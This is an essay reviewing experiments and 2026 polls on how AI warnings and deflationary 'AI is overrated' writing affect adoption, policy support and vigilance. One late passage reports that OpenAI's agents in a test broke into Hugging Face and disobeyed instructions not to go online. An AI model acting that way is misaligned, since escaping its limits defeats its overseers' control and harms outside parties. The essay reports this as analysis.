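In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) studied managers because they decide much of what companies do with AI. In November 2025 they randomly assigned about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain to watch one of three videos of about two minutes each. One summarised research on how AI raises productivity, another research on how it displaces workers, and the control video gave neutral facts about AI companies.

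The video on displaced workers lowered managers' intentions to adopt AI or argue for it by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two-thirds of the managers who watched it scored below the control group's average, compared with half of the control group. The video also lowered the number of people managers planned to employ by 0.2 standard deviations, so they weren't simply planning to hire people instead of adopting AI.

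Merritt and colleagues found that the video led managers to see more risks and fewer benefits in AI, and that these two changes explained the fall about equally. If warnings about AI work as advertisements for it, this one should have been very effective, because a program can take over someone's work only if it is good enough to do it, and replacing wages with a subscription is a standard reason to buy software.

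The video about productivity, which is much closer to a real advertisement, had no significant effect on average, though it increased advocacy among managers whose teams seldom used AI. Over 70% of the managers already felt positive about AI, so they probably learned little from the video. The warning was new to most of the sample, since only 13% had expected AI mainly to displace workers.

Middle managers may be the wrong people to test the charge on, though. They have to face the people they would dismiss, and AI may threaten their own jobs. Merritt and colleagues note that senior executives often want AI because it could cut labour costs, so the same video might have pleased a chief executive or a shareholder.

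In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 American adults either a warning about how much energy AI consumes, a text about how AI can save energy, or nothing to read. The warning lowered how much people said they would use AI in future by 9.3 points on the researchers' scale. But it didn't significantly change their choice between ordinary and AI-enabled thermostats, fridges, cameras or washing machines, or their willingness to pay for a chatbot.

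Brodeur and colleagues conclude that "optimism sells, but pessimism does not deter adoption". Their data support the claim about optimism, since the favourable text raised willingness to buy a chatbot subscription by 8.0 points and made people prefer AI-enabled thermostats. The claim about pessimism is consistent with the appliance results but hard to reconcile with the fall in intended use. The warning changed willingness to buy a subscription by an estimated −4.1 points (P = 0.23), which implies a 95% interval from about −10.7 to +2.6. The warning could therefore have reduced willingness to buy by a large amount, but it is very unlikely to have raised it as much as the favourable text did.

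Readers learn little about what AI can do from a warning about its energy use, so such a warning was unlikely to promote AI. Neither experiment used a warning about extinction. Brodeur and colleagues also found that it made almost no difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the text, but they didn't test delivery by an AI company's chief executive.

### Regulation and petitions

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether warnings raise support for rules. In the largest experiment, reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some respondents read a statement in which an invented politician predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions. Others read an optimistic statement, a balanced one, or none.

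Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Brodeur and colleagues found that their energy warning raised support for environmental regulation of AI companies by 5.4 points on a scale from −100 to 100. That result is weaker than it looks because they used a one-sided test, which counts only changes in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give a P value of about 0.054.

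Menon and Zhang, however, found no effect on policy preferences. The texts may partly explain the difference. The invented politician promised to protect workers, so respondents read a proposal along with the warning, while Menon and Zhang's respondents read a forecast and had to work out for themselves what anyone should do about it.

The questions also differed. Agreeing that politicians should do something is easier than choosing a policy. When Battiston and colleagues asked about particular measures, support for regulation rose slightly and by similar amounts whichever statement people had read, including the optimistic one, so raising the subject may have mattered more than describing a danger.

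The effect on demand for intervention didn't last. Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the same people about two months later and found no difference between the groups. Donald Trump had won an election and the German government had fallen in the meantime, which could have hidden a small effect, but a single statement evidently has little lasting influence.

Battiston and colleagues also measured willingness to act, by offering respondents three petitions on Change.org. The pessimistic statement had no significant effect on whether people said they would sign. The optimistic and balanced statements lowered the share who said they would by 3.0 and 3.5 points. Nearly 43% of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did so on the website. The researchers couldn't match those signatures to the statements people had read, so even this experiment doesn't show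 whether a warning changed real behaviour. The gap between 43% and 3% is a reason to be careful with every stated intention in this field, including the managers' plans to buy less AI.

### Public money and racing a rival

The little evidence available suggests that warnings do not increase support for giving AI companies public money, as they might if voters concluded that a powerful technology deserves it. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, the energy warning lowered support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling by 6.3 points, though this result disappears without statistical controls. The favourable text raised support by 15.4 points. Menon and Zhang also asked about funding for AI research and found policy preferences essentially unchanged.

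Fear of a rival could be a better route to public money. The main experiment on this is old. In GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, published in 2019, researchers at Oxford told all their American respondents that an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some then read one of three short articles:

- A national security official urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China.
- Elon Musk warned that the race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war.
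- Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning and appealed to the common good of humanity.

Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect, a 27% drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. The official's call to race and Hawking's warning changed agreement little. It is unclear why two similar warnings had such different effects. The respondents were also thinking about the AI of 2018.

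Other results suggest that fear of China can raise support for developing AI quickly. America's New Majority Project, a political polling project, asked people about AI policy, had them consider China becoming the world leader in AI, and then asked again. The share who preferred policies to develop AI as quickly as possible rose to 33%, which the project reports as a 14% increase. The poll had no control group, and people who are asked the same question before and after an argument can guess what the pollster is looking for. The argument was also about losing to China, and someone can believe it without thinking AI is dangerous.

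A randomized pilot, *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, asked about half of 42 people from a chat group to imagine being president when China makes an AI breakthrough. They gave higher estimates of American and Chinese cooperation, yet 38% of them authorised a strike, though that is only about eight people, too few to draw any conclusion from.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) provides a stronger hint, from a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries. Unexpectedly for the researchers, people who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of military AI. If danger convinces people that a technology is powerful, they may want their own army to have it. But the survey found only a correlation, and people who follow news about wars might both worry more about AI and want stronger armies, whatever warnings they have read. Toscano and Stone (2026) provide weaker evidence in *The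 Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*. They found that 35% of American voters agreed with an anonymous quotation about helping the country's companies win, but they didn't test whether reading it changed anybody's mind.

### Which outcomes have moved

No experiment seems to have tested whether warnings about AI act as advertising to investors. A researcher could give amateur or professional investors a sum to divide between AI shares and other shares. One group would read a description of a new model's abilities, a second would read the same description with a warning, and a third would read neither. Comparing the first two groups would separate the effect of the warning from the effect of the abilities, which no one has been able to do using share prices.

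| Outcome | Result | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief that AI could cause existential harm | Moved: up 0.25 to 0.28 on a five-point scale | Hoes and Gilardi |
| Managers' plans to adopt AI | Moved: down 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations | Merritt and colleagues |
| Stated future use of AI | Moved: down 9.3 points | Brodeur and colleagues |
| Demand for political intervention | Moved: up 6.7 percentage points, gone about two months later | Battiston and colleagues |
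| Support for more military AI | Moved: down 27% after one warning, little change after another | GovAI |
| Support for regulating AI companies | Moved weakly: up 5.4 points | Brodeur and colleagues |
| Support for AI subsidies | Moved weakly: down 6.3 points | Brodeur and colleagues |
| Concern about present harms | No consistent change | Hoes and Gilardi |
| Choice of AI appliances or a chatbot subscription | No significant change | Brodeur and colleagues |
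| Support for particular policies on automation | No significant change | UC Merced |
| Willingness to sign a petition | No significant change | Battiston and colleagues |
| Belief that AI is useful, after an extinction warning | Apparently untested | None |
| Use or purchase of AI, after an extinction warning | Apparently untested | None |
| Investors' choice of shares | Apparently untested | None |
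| Checking AI's answers or preparing for failures | Apparently untested | None |
| Attention of lawmakers and funders | Apparently untested | None |
| Effect of many warnings over months or years | Apparently untested | None |

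## Opinion surveys and the growth in use

In 2026, most Americans were worried about AI and more people around the world were using it than ever before, while the industry was issuing warnings about it. Surveys that record both worry and use in the same people give little support to the idea that fear leads people to use AI.

### The American polls of 2026

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), released on 30 September, reports that 73% of Americans were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of them thought AI was developing too fast, 8% too slowly, and a quarter at about the right pace.

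Roser (2026) asked in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* whether such results depend on the pollster. He compared five surveys that had recruited people at random, leaving out polls that anyone can sign up for because they can be badly wrong. One of those polls found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew Research Center asked a random sample the same question, it found 3%.

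In all five surveys, more people were negative about AI than positive. Four of them compare as follows.

| Survey | Dates in 2026 | Adults | Negative | Positive | In the middle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew: more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life | 22–28 June | 3,488 | 52% | 9% | 37% |
| Gallup and Bentley University: more harm or more good | 4–11 May | 3,270 | 39% | 9% | About half |
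| Quinnipiac: more harm or more good in day-to-day life | 19–23 March | 1,397 | 55% | 34% | None listed |
| Annenberg: effect on the United States over ten years | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 | 39% | 18% | 35% |

In the fifth survey, which Ipsos conducted with 2,545 adults between 9 and 13 October, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

### How wording changes the answers

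The share of Americans who are positive about AI is 9% or 34%, depending on whether the pollster offers a middle answer. 710 WOR's *Three In Four Americans Concerned About AI Growth* (2026) reports that 75% of respondents to a September CNN poll were concerned and 25% were hopeful. That poll seems to have offered only two answers. Pew found that 52% were concerned, but its result would have been almost the same as CNN's if about three-fifths of the people in the middle had leaned towards concern. The two polls may therefore describe the same opinions.

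Questions about extinction give an even wider range of answers.

| Subject of the question | Poll | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | The Argument, May–June | 27% said it was likely |
| Concern that "a technology" will end the human race | YouGov, March | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
| How much risk there is that AI could destroy humanity | Published in mid-September | About two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk |
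| Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac, September | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

The first figure comes from Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), the second from YouGov, and the third from The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

AI is a technology, so anyone who fears that AI will end the human race should also fear that a technology will. Yet YouGov's 41% is far below Quinnipiac's 73%. News between March and September may explain part of the gap, and so may YouGov's use of a panel that people sign up for. The wording also matters, because YouGov asked whether a technology "will cause" the end, while Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" survival. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could reasonably be very concerned about it and still say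 it won't happen. So Quinnipiac's result doesn't mean that 73% of Americans expect a catastrophe.

### Concern and priority

People who tell pollsters they are concerned about AI may not think about it much otherwise. Jain's poll of 3,008 registered voters also asked for their two most important issues, and only 6% included AI. A quarter of all respondents thought AI was likely to cause extinction but didn't rank it among their top two issues.

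That leaves about 2% of voters who thought extinction likely and ranked AI that highly. So roughly 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely made AI a top issue, compared with 5% or 6% of the other voters. Rounding makes these figures imprecise, but the two groups differ remarkably little given that one of them thought extinction likely.

Some of these respondents may think extinction is decades away or that no politician could prevent it. They also had only two choices, so AI could be third on many people's lists. Others may have picked "likely" without much thought. Whatever the reason, high concern in a poll is poor evidence of vigilance.

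### How many people use AI

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). OpenAI gave a total of 1.2 billion in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* on 29 September 2026. A month later Alphabet said that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier, as PPC Land reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026). Many people use both ChatGPT and Gemini, and Gemini's total isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's because a monthly count includes people who open an app only once or twice a month.

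American surveys also show fast growth, at least until late 2025. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of adults who never use AI for personal activities fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% in November, while daily users rose from 14% to 21%. Daily use at work rose from 15% to 23%. A February 2026 survey by Pew Research Center (2026) found that roughly one in four Americans used chatbots every day. Some of the earlier growth may have been in awareness rather than use, since people had used AI in maps and spam filters for years without knowing it. *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of survey research, notes that the public is now knowingly using AI tools on a large scale for the first time.

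### Why the shared rise does not show that fear sells

Worry and use have both grown since 2021. That year, about twice as many of Pew's respondents were more concerned than excited as were more excited than concerned, and by 2026 the ratio was more than five to one. (Pew's 2021 question described AI as "computer programs" and defined it first, which may have made it sound tamer.)

But concern about AI didn't rise in step with its use. Pew Research Center (2026) shows that by June 2025, 50% of respondents were already more concerned than excited and 10% more excited than concerned, a ratio of five to one. The change over the following year, to 52% and 9%, is small enough to be chance, although use was growing fast. In Gallup (2026), the share who said AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, while ChatGPT's weekly users multiplied by eight. The share then rose to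 39% in 2026.

Even if worry and use had risen together every year, different people could have been responsible for each. Suppose a town of 100 people changes like this:

| | Users | Worried users | Non-users | Worried non-users | All worried people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First year | 30 | 10 | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| Second year | 50 | 15 | 50 | 35 | 50 |

Use of AI and worry about it have both risen substantially. Yet users were less likely than non-users to be worried in both years. The share who were worried rose from 43% to 70% among non-users but fell slightly among users, from 33% to 30%.

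Country averages can mislead in the same way. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports Gallup's finding that people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to fear more for the future, which Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West". But the people who are afraid may not be the ones who use AI every day. Rich countries also have older populations and more office jobs that AI might replace, and either could make people more nervous.

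A useful product can spread even when people fear it. Someone who thinks AI may cause extinction is no safer for writing emails without it, just as an investor with the same fear is no safer for refusing to buy AI shares. Many users also have little choice, because their employer has adopted AI or it came with their phone.

The growth figures can't show whether warnings increased or reduced use. OpenAI's users grew eightfold between 2023 and October 2025, but only by about half in the following year, when the warnings were loudest. The more likely reason for the slowdown is that a company with 800 million users has fewer people left to attract, though a critic could argue that the warnings put people off.

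### Worry and use in the same people

People who use AI tend to be less worried about it. In a poll on 6–9 March 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 47% of Americans expected AI's effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative. Among those who had seen others use AI but had never used it themselves, 62% did.

For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania divided people by how often they had used AI in the past month. The table shows the share of each group who expected AI to have a negative effect over the next ten years.

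| Negative effect on | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The United States overall | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Education and skills | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Employment and jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Personal privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |

Heavy users were much more hopeful about the country, but just as worried about jobs and privacy. People evidently use AI despite these worries, which don't go away with use.

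In the same survey, people who used AI tended to be less pessimistic about it, but comparing age groups misleadingly suggests the opposite. Adults under 30 were more likely than those aged 65 and over to have used AI in the past month (85% against 66%) and to expect it to have a negative effect on the country (47% against 30%).

Annenberg's spring survey shows no sign that fear of losing work to AI goes with heavier use, as one might expect if that fear drove people to learn AI. Among people with jobs, about 42% of heavy users and 46% of non-users were worried. Among all respondents, heavy users were more worried than non-users (31% versus 26%), but more of the non-users had no job to lose.

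None of these comparisons shows what causes what. Using AI may reassure people, or pessimism may keep them from using it. People with certain jobs or more education may also be more hopeful and more likely to use it.

### Following the same people over time

Annenberg's survey is also a panel. Annenberg interviewed 1,330 adults between 17 February and 20 March, and 1,241 of them again between 16 June and 19 July.

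The share of these people who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country barely changed, falling by 1.4 percentage points (95% interval −5.1 to +2.3). The panel could detect large shifts, since it recorded a 12.5-point rise in opposition to new data centres in people's own area. People can evidently become more opposed to data centres without becoming more pessimistic about AI.

The share of respondents who reported using AI almost every day fell from 22% to 16%, and the share who said they never used it rose from 16% to 21%. Students may use AI less in summer, which could explain some of the drop, and the companies' worldwide totals could have kept growing while American use dipped. Still, the survey results are a reason not to assume that each new total means more use everywhere.

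The share of non-users with a negative outlook rose from 46% to 54%, while among heavy users it fell from 34% to 29%. The gap could have widened without anyone changing their mind, because the groups didn't contain the same people both times. If a worried heavy user stops using AI, the remaining heavy users are more hopeful on average, and non-users may become gloomier.

The most useful figure would be the correlation between the change in each person's outlook and the change in how often that person uses AI. If warnings lead the people they frighten to use AI more, those who became more worried should have increased their use. Annenberg didn't publish this correlation, but it could be calculated from the survey data. After allowing for the survey's weighting, a panel of this size could detect a correlation as weak as about 0.07. A positive correlation could also have another explanation,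 because news of an impressive model could make someone both more worried about AI and more interested in it.

### Before and after the September warnings

The best comparison for September comes from Quinnipiac, which asked the same question in March and late September. The share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives went from 55% to 53%, and the share who expected more good stayed at 34%. With about 1,400 people in each poll, a change of less than around four points could be due to chance. So the warnings, and the attack on Hugging Face before them, don't seem to have greatly changed how people expected AI to affect their own lives.

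Americans were already worried about the pace of development. In a poll on 9–11 May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% thought it was too fast. Three weeks later, YouGov (2026) asked a slightly different question, and 71% of Democrats, 59% of independents and 66% of Republicans thought so. AP-NORC's 64% in late September is no higher, although the pollsters' different methods could hide a modest rise.

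Other polls suggest that concern did grow. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a survey of 18–21 September in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. Reuters reported the next day, in *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), that worry had reached a record. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared the same week as the warnings, but an increase since an earlier poll could have begun long before then.

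These results are consistent if people became more afraid of a catastrophe but not more pessimistic about daily life. The fear also seems to have grown mainly among liberals. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals with this worry rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. If warnings had frightened everyone who heard them, conservatives should have become more worried too. Conservatives may have heard fewer warnings, or liberals may have come to distrust the industry for political reasons.

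The warnings don't seem to have made the public want AI companies to move faster. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 47% wanted companies to slow down and another 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Only 3% trusted the leaders of AI companies a lot, and 45% didn't trust them at all. Executives whom so few people trust are badly placed to sell AI by describing its power, though people who distrust them can still try a chatbot and find it useful.

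No pollster seems to have measured whether the September warnings made people think AI more capable. In Annenberg's spring survey, 57% of Americans already thought AI would have a positive effect on medical research. The share was 72% among heavy users and 31% among non-users. There is also no good measure of AI use before and after the warnings. OpenAI announced that it had 1.2 billion users three weeks after Coxon resigned, but almost all of the growth since the previous October must have come before his resignation.

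## Whether playing AI down lowers attention to failures

No experiment seems to have tested whether people who read that AI is overrated check its answers less often or prepare less for its failures. The evidence is therefore indirect, and some of it comes from research on other subjects, such as control rooms and tornado warnings. Most of the writers accused of spreading complacency say they want more vigilance, though often about different failures from the ones that worry their critics.

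### The case for playing AI down

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made one of the best-known deflationary arguments in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, and they expect AI to bring substantial change over decades. They think people can stay in control of it without drastic new policies. A better model affects the economy only after companies have built products with it and organisations have rearranged their work. Electric power barely raised measured productivity for nearly 40 years, until factory owners redesigned their buildings around it.

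One of their examples is a program that the medical software company Epic made to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it was partly copying the doctors. Doubting the test results would have made a hospital safer.

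Narayanan and Kapoor call an AI catastrophe caused by a system with the wrong goals a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. They think it resembles the risk from an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and further measurements settled the matter, whereas no measurement could settle the chance of nuclear war in the next decade. If AI is a normal technology, they argue, then entrenched discrimination, inequality and mass surveillance are "far more important".

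They still want governments to prepare for catastrophes, mainly by making society more resilient. For example, a request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster, so they would put more effort into email filters and safer browsers than into training models to refuse. Those defences would also work against human criminals.

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna are much harsher about the technology. Their book *The AI Con* (2025) describes a US Senate forum in late 2023 at which Senator Chuck Schumer asked the guests for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI will kill everyone. Answers ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna think such numbers let powerful people imagine themselves as heroes while "turning away from the very real threats to actual people". In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his young daughters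 because a face recognition program had matched his driving licence to footage of another man. Three years later, a false match led to the arrest of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant and began having contractions in custody.

In both cases a machine made a mistake and people trusted it. If the detectives had read *The AI Con*, they might have looked harder at the photographs. The net.wars review of *The AI Con* (2025) reports Bender and Hanna's conclusion that hype doesn't have to be true to do harm, which is the reverse of the charge that playing AI down makes people complacent.

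Green (2026) argues in *Deconstructing AI Hype* that hype concentrates power and money in the AI industry and leaves the public with little say. He thinks this matters more than whether the industry describes AI accurately, and he recommends organised opposition instead of better technical education. Someone who accepted this argument could think AI extremely capable and still be very vigilant about the companies.

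Attention to one kind of harm can still reduce attention to another. Narayanan and Kapoor said in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that they would write less about AI's present and near-term effects and more about the medium term. The label "normal" may also mislead people who know only the title. A legal scholar reviewing the essay for Jotwell expects the phrase to be misunderstood, and points out that the essay's argument against drastic intervention doesn't extend to laws on deepfakes, misinformation or lost jobs.

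### The charge of false comfort

Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, accused AI skeptics of complacency in *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* (December 2024). He divided AI's critics into those who think it is "fake and sucks" and those who think it is "real and dangerous". He argued that the first group focuses on what AI does badly while developers extend what it can do at its best. He pointed out that Gary Marcus had mocked GPT-2 and GPT-3 for mistakes on prompts that GPT-4 later answered correctly.

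Newton's main example of a danger these critics overlook came from Amazon's chief security officer, who discussed attackers' use of generative AI. The number of attempted attacks Amazon saw each day rose from about 100 million to 750 million within six or seven months. Newton thought that people who expect AI to be a passing fad have no reason to prepare for such an increase.

In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus replied the next day that Newton had set up a false choice, because even a stupid AI can be dangerous if people use it to make propaganda or let it choose targets for weapons. He said that sceptics tend to document risks, and that few of them "are known for comforting people". He agreed with Newton that society should prepare, and wrote that governments should start at once on measures such as a global treaty, even if there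 were only a 5% chance that he was wrong about progress slowing down.

Other sceptics also denied thinking AI was fake. Karpf, in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, summed up his view as "AI is real, but the hype is manufactured". Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences* argued that people often exclude critics from the discussion until a technology's harms are too obvious to ignore. If that is right, mocking sceptics lowers vigilance too.

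Newton's critics are right that he mixed up two groups. He partly concedes this when he writes that Marcus "doesn’t say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly" but is useful to people who do. Neither writer had evidence on whether readers remember Marcus's doubts and forget his warnings.

The charge became more political in 2026. Dan Kagan-Kans argued in Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* that left-wing intellectuals had settled on the view that chatbots are glorified autocomplete. If AI is fake, he wrote, the only thing left to do is say so, and if a bubble is about to burst, even that is unnecessary. Bregman, in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI* (2026), compared the sceptics to climate deniers who kept changing their objection. He also blamed journalists, saying that no major news site put Mythos on its front page the day Anthropic announced it. Even if that is true, it doesn't show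 that sceptics caused the neglect, because editors ignore plenty of technical news.

A hostile reply in Aftermath accused Kagan-Kans of inventing opponents and treating generative AI as if it were the only technology that matters. In *The Critics are Right* (2026), Bracy mostly sided with him but acknowledged that he had drawn thoughtful rebuttals.

Later events suggest that deflationary writing had not made the left complacent about AI. The Nation was one of four magazines that Kagan-Kans quoted as dismissing AI's abilities, but on 14 September it published *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), which advised readers to be afraid and "regulate aggressively". By then YouGov was finding that liberals worried much more than conservatives about AI ending humanity. Liberals might have become worried sooner without the sceptics, but the poll at least shows that a deflationary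 consensus among left-wing writers does not keep left-wing readers calm.

Some deflationary writing does offer comfort, despite what Marcus says. Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) wrote in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* on 17 September that friends, neighbours and relatives were asking them for an explanation and perhaps "some reassurance". They answered "no worries, we’ve got you!" and gave a reading list. They meant to calm people about an apocalypse, and the list includes their own book about wrongful arrests and other present harms.

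### Failures of weak systems and failures of strong ones

The sepsis program and the face recognition software caused harm because they were worse than people thought. A system can also cause harm because it is better than people think, for example by breaking into a computer that the owner thought was secure. Telling people that AI is weak should make them more careful about the first danger and less careful about the second.

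An example with invented numbers can show how one message has both effects. Suppose that people take a precaution only when it costs less than the loss they expect without it. An office worker can check an AI's answer for $5, and an undetected error would cost $500. A hospital can strengthen its computer defences for $100,000, and a successful AI-assisted attack would cost $5 million. The worker and the hospital's managers then hear that AI is overrated.

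| | Estimated chance before | Estimated chance after | Expected loss before | Expected loss after | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office worker: the answer is wrong | 0.5% | 5% | $2.50 | $25 | Starts checking |
| Hospital: an AI-assisted attack succeeds | 4% | 1% | $200,000 | $50,000 | Stops paying for defences |

If AI really is unreliable and attackers really can use it well, the message helps the worker and harms the hospital.

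Narayanan and Kapoor's theory allows for this difference. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), their reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, explains that slow adoption limits how fast AI can replace workers but doesn't limit attackers, who needn't wait for a large organisation to change its habits. They accept that AI may give attackers the advantage for a while, putting schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. They want governments to pay for testing and repairs in such places, but they oppose strict controls on who may have powerful AI because they think controls would gain only a few months. People can reject that policy without accusing Narayanan and Kapoor of complacency.

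*AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that a slow start doesn't show that AI resembles earlier technologies, although it says that some policies proposed by people who see a resemblance may be right anyway. This matters for the second kind of failure, because experience with electricity is a poor guide if AI can later do things that no earlier technology could.

Many real failures happen when AI is more capable than expected in one respect and less reliable in another. OpenAI's agents, for example, were better at breaking into Hugging Face than people would have expected, and worse at obeying their instructions not to go online. A sceptic who had warned OpenAI that language models are unreliable would have been right and could have led the company to build a stronger barrier, whereas one who had said the agents were too stupid to get out would have done damage.

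The agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and nobody had given them access to anything important. This is also a problem for one of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments. They expected a system that disregarded its instructions to fail in minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with important ones, and they thought risks came mostly from using AI rather than from developing it.

### When people check an AI's answers

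Experiments suggest that admitting an AI's limits makes people rely on it less. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao, Vorvoreanu and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, and some of them had help from an invented AI search engine that was sometimes wrong. When its answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly. An impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

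That is good evidence about a doubt attached to a particular answer, which shows the user which answer to check. A newspaper article saying that AI is overrated doesn't do this, so its readers may distrust correct answers as much as wrong ones.

People who see a program make mistakes may reject it even when it performs better than they do. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let some participants watch a statistical model make forecasts, then asked all participants to stake a bonus on either the model or a human forecaster. Those who had seen the model's errors were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human. Choosing the human wasn't useful vigilance, because the human made more errors than the model.

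*Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) measured vigilance more directly in a laboratory. In the study, 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with a computer aid that diagnosed faults, and the researchers recorded how much information each person looked up before accepting a diagnosis. Some participants had encountered wrong diagnoses during training, while others had only been told that the aid could fail. Those who had encountered failures checked more, though still less than they should have. If this holds for chatbots, catching an AI's mistakes first-hand will make people more vigilant than a general warning that it makes them. However, the sample was very small, and the simulation was very different from a conversation.

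Knowing how AI works may also make people less eager to use it. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), Tully, Longoni and Appel found, in data from several countries and six further studies, that people who knew less about AI were usually more willing to use it. These people were more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe when it did something that seemed to need human qualities, such as writing a poem. Their greater willingness didn't come from thinking AI more capable. The link between knowing less and being more willing was weaker for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities.

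This suggests that Bender and Hanna's approach, explaining that a chatbot is a program that strings words together, could put people off using AI more effectively than a list of its errors. But Tully and colleagues mostly compared people who already differed in knowledge, so another difference between them could explain the result. They also measured willingness to use AI rather than attention to its failures. A person who avoids chatbots won't be misled by one, but may pay no more attention to what a bank or the police do with AI.

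### False alarms and successful preparation

Calling a warning "hype" amounts to telling people that it was a false alarm. Research on false alarms is therefore the closest substitute for a study of whether playing AI down leaves people less prepared for AI that is stronger than they expect.

About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms, after allowing for other differences. When the share of warnings that were false alarms was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher. The obvious explanation is that people stop taking shelter.

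Surveys don't clearly support that explanation. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern states. People's beliefs about how often warnings were false did not correlate with the actual false alarm rate in their county, and that rate didn't predict whether they said they took shelter. People may not do what they say they do, so the deaths are probably better evidence. But if people don't know how often the alarms are false, it is unclear how false alarms could have made them careless.

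The tornado deaths give some support to Jones, who accuses the technology industry of crying wolf. If exaggerated warnings make people ignore the next one, then exposing exaggeration early could protect vigilance. But by the same evidence, calling a sound warning hype could do harm, because people may then ignore later warnings too. Everyone can see within an hour or so whether a tornado has come, but a warning that AI may become dangerous "soon" has no such deadline. Most people will rely on commentators to tell them whether it was false, and the commentators may be wrong.

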